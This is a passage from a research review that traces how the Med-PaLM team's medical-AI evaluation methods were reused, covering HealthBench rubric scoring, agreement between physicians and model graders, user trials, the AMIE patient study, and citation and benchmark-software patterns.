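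The raters also guessed whether a person or a machine had written each answer and were correct about 61% of the time, so blinding was only partly effective. The same could be true of the Med-PaLM studies, where the model's answers were much longer than the physicians'.

AfriMed-QA, the African question set on which Google later tested MedGemma, falls between the two groups. Its human raters, like Med-PaLM's, looked for omissions and possible harm. Its lead author, Tobi Olatunji, is from outside Google, and most of its questions come from contributors across Africa. But Mercy Asiedu and Katherine Heller of Google Research co-wrote both AfriMed-QA and EquityMedQA, so AfriMed-QA can't count as independent uptake.

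### HealthBench: a separate checklist for each conversation

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, changed who rates the answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to create 5,000 realistic health conversations. Each ends with a user's message, and the model being tested writes the reply. Doctors wrote a rubric for each conversation that awards points for what a good reply should do and deducts points for what it should not. TechRound reports a total of 48,562 criteria, each worth up to 10 points.

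A model grader, GPT-4.1, then checks the reply against one criterion at a time. The score is the sum of the points for every criterion met, including penalties, divided by the maximum possible. Suppose a parent writes that their two-year-old has had diarrhoea since yesterday and asks what to do. A rubric might look like this invented example:

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
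| Advises small, frequent drinks or rehydration solution | +8 | Met | Met |
| Lists signs of dehydration that need a doctor | +10 | Met | Met |
| Asks about fever or blood in the stool | +5 | Not met | Not met |
| Uses plain language | +2 | Met | Met |
| Recommends an adult anti-diarrhoea drug | −9 | Not met | Met |

The maximum is 25, the sum of the positive points. Reply A earns 20 and scores 0.80. Reply B is identical except that it recommends the drug, so it earns 11 and scores 0.44.

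Karan Singhal, first author of both Med-PaLM papers, moved to OpenAI and is the last-named author of the HealthBench paper. The NEJM AI podcast episode *OpenAI’s Karan Singal on HealthBench and the Future of Medical AI* presents both projects as parts of his career. Natarajan is not an author of the HealthBench paper. HealthBench is therefore good evidence that the Med-PaLM team's ideas spread beyond Google, but much weaker evidence of Natarajan's own influence or of adoption by researchers unconnected to the team.

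Like Med-PaLM's evaluation, the benchmark tests written answers and relies on physicians to decide what a good answer contains. Two of its five scoring categories, accuracy and completeness, largely overlap with the original axes on incorrect and missing content. It adds multi-turn conversations, which the Med-PaLM team had listed as missing from its own tests. It drops the fixed rating form, the lay raters and the separate questions about harm and bias. The largest change is that no doctor reads the answers being scored, so testing a new model requires only computing time.

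Independent groups have taken up this format. *MedRealMM* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from 5,620 consultations on a Chinese online health service, including the photographs patients had uploaded. A language model drafted a rubric for each case, and physicians revised it until they had no more corrections. Some leading models met at least as many positive criteria as the doctor who had handled the case, but they also incurred more penalties. Zhou and colleagues name HealthBench as one precedent for this kind of scoring and mention MultiMedQA only as an early test of medical knowledge.

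A newer version, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases from clinicians' own work. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), the benchmark's scores are adjusted for answer length. Med-PaLM 2's rankings had no such adjustment.

### How far raters and graders agree

A model grader can only be as reliable as the physicians' judgments used to check it. OpenAI published 60,896 such judgments on whether a reply met a criterion, usually with two physicians per case. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences in strictness between physicians explained little of this, since the physician's identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in judgments. Most of the variation was specific to the case. Disagreement was much more likely when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, but no more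 likely when the medicine was uncertain. Clearer questions might therefore improve agreement more than stricter raters would.

General scales may also be harder to apply consistently than case-specific ones. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), two actors played each of ten scenarios, and total scores on the case-specific rubric ranked the doctors and AI systems very similarly both times (0.915, where 1 means identical rankings). Ratings on a general scale adapted from PACES varied more. Ten scenarios are too few to settle this, but the result helps explain why researchers moved away from fixed forms like Med-PaLM's.

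Simple agreement rates overstate how well a lenient grader performs. Physicians marked 77% of the HealthBench criteria as met, so a grader that marked every criterion as met would agree with them 77% of the time. OpenAI instead used macro-F1, which averages a grader's accuracy at identifying met and unmet criteria. A grader that marked everything as met would score about 0.44 on this measure. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) obtained 0.707 when it repeated the check on a sample. OpenAI justifies using GPT-4.1 as the grader by arguing that it agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other.

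Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, showed how much a model's score can depend on the grader. They had a small open-weight model answer 500 HealthBench questions and scored the same answers with two graders. The model scored 0.247 with GPT-4.1 and 0.420, or 70% higher, with the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. For their own benchmark, MR-Bench, they returned to multiple choice, with questions about drugs and procedures drawn from 1,000 hospital admissions. This makes the scoring consistent but doesn't assess written answers.

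Other results suggest that the problem is narrower than this comparison implies. *Health-SCORE* (2026) repeated a HealthBench evaluation with OpenAI's o3 as the grader instead of GPT-4.1 and reached the same conclusions about which methods worked better. Zhou and colleagues found that three graders gave scores within 3% of each other on MedRealMM. Both studies used stronger graders than GPT-4.1-mini. Ren and colleagues tested only one model, so their experiment cannot show whether a different grader would change a ranking. HealthBench scores are best compared only when the same grader produced them.

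Researchers can also test a grader before using it. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, compared five candidate graders with physicians on 6,853 judgments. It focused mainly on criteria that physicians had marked as not met, where a grader that approves everything fails. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, collected judgments from two separate groups, of 90 and 45 physicians. Its specially trained grader reached a macro-F1 of 0.844 against one group and 0.808 against the other.

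A reliable grader still cannot penalise an error that the rubric does not mention. If Reply A in the example above had given dangerously wrong instructions for mixing the rehydration solution, it would still have scored 0.80. Farrow, Li and colleagues tested this in *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) by planting a single medical error in otherwise unchanged answers. On all three benchmarks they tried, including HealthBench, the score most often stayed the same. HealthBench scored the original answer higher 59.9% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing.

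Clinicians and medical students reviewed a sample of the planted errors, and 80.3% of their verdicts were that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Wrong doses were among the errors that rubrics detected least well. Med-PaLM's general question about incorrect content in principle lets a rater report any error, but the rater must know enough to notice it. Farrow and colleagues found that when a model did the grading, general criteria separated good answers from faulty ones even less well than specific criteria did. The general questions therefore lost much of their usefulness when a model replaced the doctor.

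### Testing what people do with the answers

A perfect rating for an answer cannot show whether the person who asked will understand it and act on it. Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford tested this in a randomised trial, reported in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025). They gave medical scenarios written by doctors to 1,298 members of the British public and asked them what condition might be responsible and what to do next, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some participants used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

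Given the full scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Participants often left out important details, and they didn't always use the right suggestion when the model made it. Neither exam-style scores nor tests in which another language model simulated the patient predicted these failures.

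A study that only rated the models' answers would have found the 94.9% but missed the trial's other results. The trial also raises a doubt about AMIE's results with trained actors, who may describe their symptoms more fully than a worried member of the public would. However, the trial's own participants were also acting out scenarios, and its models date from 2024. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, so the gap may have changed.

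A 2026 study in *The Lancet*, listed by Google Research among Natarajan's publications, has since tested AMIE with real patients. Patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent primary care appointment, while a physician watched every conversation and could stop it under preset safety criteria. Of the 114 people who enrolled, 98 completed both the chat and the appointment. The physicians never had to stop a conversation, though they noted one hallucination and added clinical information in five cases. With only 98 patients, the true rate of conversations that need to be stopped could still be as high as about 3%.

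Clinicians rated the conversations favourably in 87% to 100% of cases, depending on the criterion, and patients in 48% to 96%. In 44 visits, the doctor read the transcript beforehand and completed a survey. The doctors found the transcript helpful for preparation in 33 of those visits and thought it might have changed what they did in 25. These findings depend on real complaints and on a doctor who then sees the patient, so ratings of isolated answers could not have produced them.

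*Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) points out that the study had no comparison group, took place at one Boston hospital and was funded by Google's parent company. The study shows that supervised use is feasible. Without a comparison group, it cannot show that patients were better off than they would have been with a questionnaire, a nurse's call or no preparation. It also cannot show how safe AMIE would be without a physician watching.

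## Which parts of the work are cited and reused

An online catalogue called Awesome LLM Papers lists 1,963 citations for the first Med-PaLM paper by Singhal and colleagues. The catalogue gives no date or database for the count, and it labels the paper "Nature 2022", although the preprint appeared in December 2022 and the journal version in 2023. The count is therefore only a rough sign that many researchers cite the paper. Only some of them reuse the work, by taking test questions or a rating method from it. Others cite Med-PaLM as background or as a score to beat.

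### Why authors cite Med-PaLM

Papers still cite Med-PaLM as background in 2026. Jamil, Kavak and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of a Source-Grounded Medical LLM for Clinical Decision Support*, present a Turkish medical model and call the first Med-PaLM study one of the earliest influential ones in the field. They credit it with showing why human evaluation matters. Singhal and colleagues used human raters in that study because they considered BLEU, which scores an answer by the words and phrases it shares with a reference text, inadequate for medical answers. Jamil and colleagues repeat this argument, but most of the results they highlight come from automatic measures. One is ROUGE, a similar overlap measure, and their model scores 0.83 on the version that compares single words.

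In *SDoH-Aware Narrative Anchoring Bias in Medical LLMs for Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support*, Choudhury and Saha (2026) cite MultiMedQA as evidence that models can answer professional questions, then argue that accuracy is not enough. They tested three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model, on 300 multiple-choice cases, each told in three patient voices with the same correct answer. With a plain prompt, the largest model chose the correct option 56.3% of the time but was correct in all three voices for only 40.3% of cases. In 32% of cases, it got at least one version right and another wrong. Telling it to ignore writing style and patient background did not significantly improve its accuracy.

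The Med-PaLM team asked clinicians to judge whether answers were biased. Choudhury and Saha instead test for unequal treatment using exam questions that software can mark. This is much cheaper, but it works only if the three versions of a case have the same correct answer, and Choudhury and Saha did not ask a physician to confirm that.

The Clinical Camel and Meditron papers used Google's results mainly as scores to beat. Citations of this kind become outdated quickly. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models, including six medical models, three of which were Google's MedGemma models. It left out other medical models as severely outdated.

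Researchers kept reusing the test questions, as in the Meditron paper, after interest in the scores had faded. Researchers outside Google have borrowed the rating method less often, and the clearest independent example is the 2023 comparison of ChatGPT with ophthalmologists.

### What published studies measure

In the largest systematic review, *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (2026), Chen, Alyakin and colleagues used language models to help sort 4,609 peer-reviewed studies published between January 2022 and September 2025.

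| Material used to test the model | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated scenarios | 1,857 | 40% |
| Exam-style tasks | 1,704 | 37% |
| Real patient data | 1,048 | 23% |

Exam-style studies are therefore common but not a majority. Only 19 studies, all in the real-data group, were prospective randomised trials. At least a quarter of all the studies had sample sizes below 30, much smaller than even the 140 questions in the first Med-PaLM rating study.

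The categories describe what researchers showed the model, not how they judged its answers. A study of simulated patients may count only correct diagnoses, which makes it closer to an exam than to Med-PaLM's ratings. Patient communication and education, the tasks most like HealthSearchQA's consumer questions, made up 17% of the tasks that Chen and colleagues recorded. That figure does not show how many of the studies had clinicians check for harm or omissions.

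*A systematic review of large language model (LLM) evaluations in clinical medicine* (2025) found that accuracy was the most common measure, at 21.78%. That is probably a share of all the measures recorded, since it seems too low to be a share of studies. An earlier review in JAMA, led by Suhana Bedi of Stanford, found that nearly all studies measured accuracy, while far fewer measured fairness or bias and very few used data from real patient care. These reviews suggest that the field adopted MultiMedQA's accuracy scoring much more than its clinician ratings of harm and bias.

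Researchers have continued to use human ratings. The QUEST framework, derived from a review of studies with human raters, includes headings for the quality of information, understanding and reasoning, and safety and harm. Med-PaLM's axes cover similar topics, but this is weak evidence of borrowing because almost any doctor asked to check medical advice would look for errors and danger. Interest in more realistic tests has also grown. Bang and co-authors' 2025 review of 39 medical benchmarks describes a shift from testing knowledge to assessing practice.

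Med-PaLM also probably did not cause the wave of exam studies. Chen and colleagues found that ChatGPT and related OpenAI models accounted for 65.7% of the models evaluated, and Google's Gemini and Bard for 13.1%. Specialised medical models accounted for only 6.45% of the evaluations in the 2025 review. ChatGPT came out a few weeks before the Med-PaLM preprint, and doctors could paste exam questions into it from a browser.

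### What the evaluation software includes

Many researchers use the tests included in a standard software package. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, maintains one of the most widely used packages, an open-source program that puts fixed sets of questions to a model and scores the answers. A single command runs its MultiMedQA group of tests, which contains MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and the six MMLU subjects that the Med-PaLM team selected. The group leaves out LiveQA, MedicationQA and HealthSearchQA, whose open-ended questions have no option letter for the program to check.

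A researcher can therefore report a MultiMedQA result without anyone reading a written answer. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, has a medical leaderboard that uses the same four multiple-choice datasets. These tools spread only the multiple-choice part of Google's collection to people who may never have read the Med-PaLM papers.

The later suites moved away from this selection. MedHELM, from Stanford, organises its tests around the tasks clinicians do, such as writing notes and communicating with patients. It keeps PubMedQA and MedicationQA from the seven datasets. Warner and colleagues object that MedHELM depends largely on restricted data, which prevents outsiders from repeating its results.

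Medmarks, Warner and colleagues' alternative, consists of 30 openly available benchmarks. Software can check the answers in 19 of them, including MedQA and MedMCQA. The other 11, including MedicationQA, are open-ended and need a model to grade the answers. Warner and colleagues credit all three datasets to their creators. They mention MultiMedQA separately, as a suite that has "mostly saturated" because it mainly tests recall of medical knowledge.

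That description fits the exam questions but not the consumer questions, which a model cannot master by recalling the right option. It suggests that these researchers now use the name MultiMedQA mainly for the multiple-choice datasets. Even for those, saturation depends on the model. Medmarks includes many small models, which lowered its average MedQA score to 78.4%. The average on MedMCQA was 65.6%. Both datasets leave far less room for improvement than MedXpertQA, a newer exam-style benchmark on which the average was about 24%.

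The Medmarks developers noticed that models sometimes chose the right option but lost the mark for answering in the wrong format, so they wrote a marking function that accepts the option letter, the full text of the option, or both. The same formatting problem may have lowered Clinical Camel's scores in the earlier Meditron comparison.

The other problem is the quality of reference answers, which led Singhal and colleagues to set aside those supplied with MedicationQA. For most of its open-ended tests, Medmarks uses two model graders to compare each answer with a reference. Warner and colleagues remark that some newer graders have enough knowledge to correct a poor reference answer, which they call both a benefit and an issue. If the reference gives an outdated dose and the tested model gives the current one, a knowledgeable grader might accept the answer while a more literal one would mark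 it wrong, so the score depends on the grader's knowledge as well as the reference.

Newer tools also reuse choices made in earlier ones. When a dataset had no prompt, the Medmarks team took one from Stanford's HELM software or EleutherAI's program. Datasets already in the standard packages are easier to reuse, which gives the multiple-choice sets a lasting advantage over HealthSearchQA.

### HealthSearchQA without an answer key

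HealthSearchQA has no reference answers, so anyone who uses its questions must pay clinicians to rate the replies or find a substitute for clinicians. Google's researchers mostly used raters.

OLAPH, a 2024 study by a group at Korea University, introduced MedLFQA, which combines HealthSearchQA with LiveQA, MedicationQA and another set of consumer questions. The group had GPT-4 write the missing reference answers, along with lists of statements that a good answer must contain and others that would be nice to include. Software can then count how many of these statements a model's answer supports or contradicts. For "Is blood in phlegm serious?", a required statement might be that someone coughing up a lot of blood needs emergency care.

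This makes HealthSearchQA usable without a panel of doctors and resembles the rubrics that OpenAI introduced with HealthBench a year later. The drawback is that the standard for a good answer comes from a language model. If GPT-4 leaves out a warning, a tested model gets no credit for including it, and a model that writes like GPT-4 may score better than it should. The Med-PaLM team had wanted clinicians to make these judgements, so MedLFQA reuses the team's questions but replaces its evaluation method.

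Other researchers mention HealthSearchQA mainly to explain why they built something else. In *ThReadMed-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) list it among datasets that test only one question at a time. They also wrongly group it with datasets that have fixed reference answers, so they probably did not work with it directly. To fill both gaps, their benchmark uses 2,437 conversations from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people ask verified professionals health questions. Every conversation has at least two follow-up questions, and a professional answered every question.

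Munnangi and Savage test a model by giving it each patient's questions in order and having GPT-4o compare its replies with the physician's. A reply gets full marks only if its explanation, next steps, warnings and level of urgency all match the physician's and it adds no factual errors. It gets half marks if it has one important omission and no marks if it contains a dangerous error. This single score combines several criteria that were separate on Med-PaLM's form, including consensus, missing content and harm.

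On 238 test conversations, GPT-5 did best but earned full marks for only 41.2% of its replies. Across the five models tested, the rate of wrong answers roughly tripled between the first and third questions. HealthSearchQA could not have revealed this decline because its questions have no follow-ups. However, the low scores may partly reflect the strict standard. The professionals' replies average about 70 tokens, or roughly 50 words, and a busy doctor's short forum post is not always the best answer.

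### What citation counts leave out

Even a complete count of papers that use these datasets would not show how many teams chose them because of Med-PaLM. As Singhal and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint, Liévin and colleagues had already tested a version of GPT-3 on MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA, with prompts for step-by-step reasoning. A later team that uses the same three datasets may have followed Liévin, the datasets' creators or Google. The six MMLU subjects are a more useful clue, because a team working independently could easily have picked a different set from the 57 available. Clinical Camel, EleutherAI's task group and Hugging Face's leaderboard all use the same six as Med-PaLM.

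Citation counts can also miss influence. Someone who runs EleutherAI's task group may cite only the software or the original datasets, even though the Med-PaLM team put the collection together. A paper that cites Med-PaLM once in its introduction also counts as much as one that copies the entire Med-PaLM rating form.

Natarajan's individual share is even harder to measure. Citation databases count all of the preprint's citations for each of its thirty authors, whether they designed the rating form, trained the model or advised on one part of the study. His staff page at Google Research does not separate these contributions either. It presents Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2 as the first AI systems to reach passing and expert scores on US licensing exam questions, which emphasizes the exam results rather than the rating form or HealthSearchQA. Only records of who proposed what, or detailed accounts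 from the people involved, could show which of these ideas were his.
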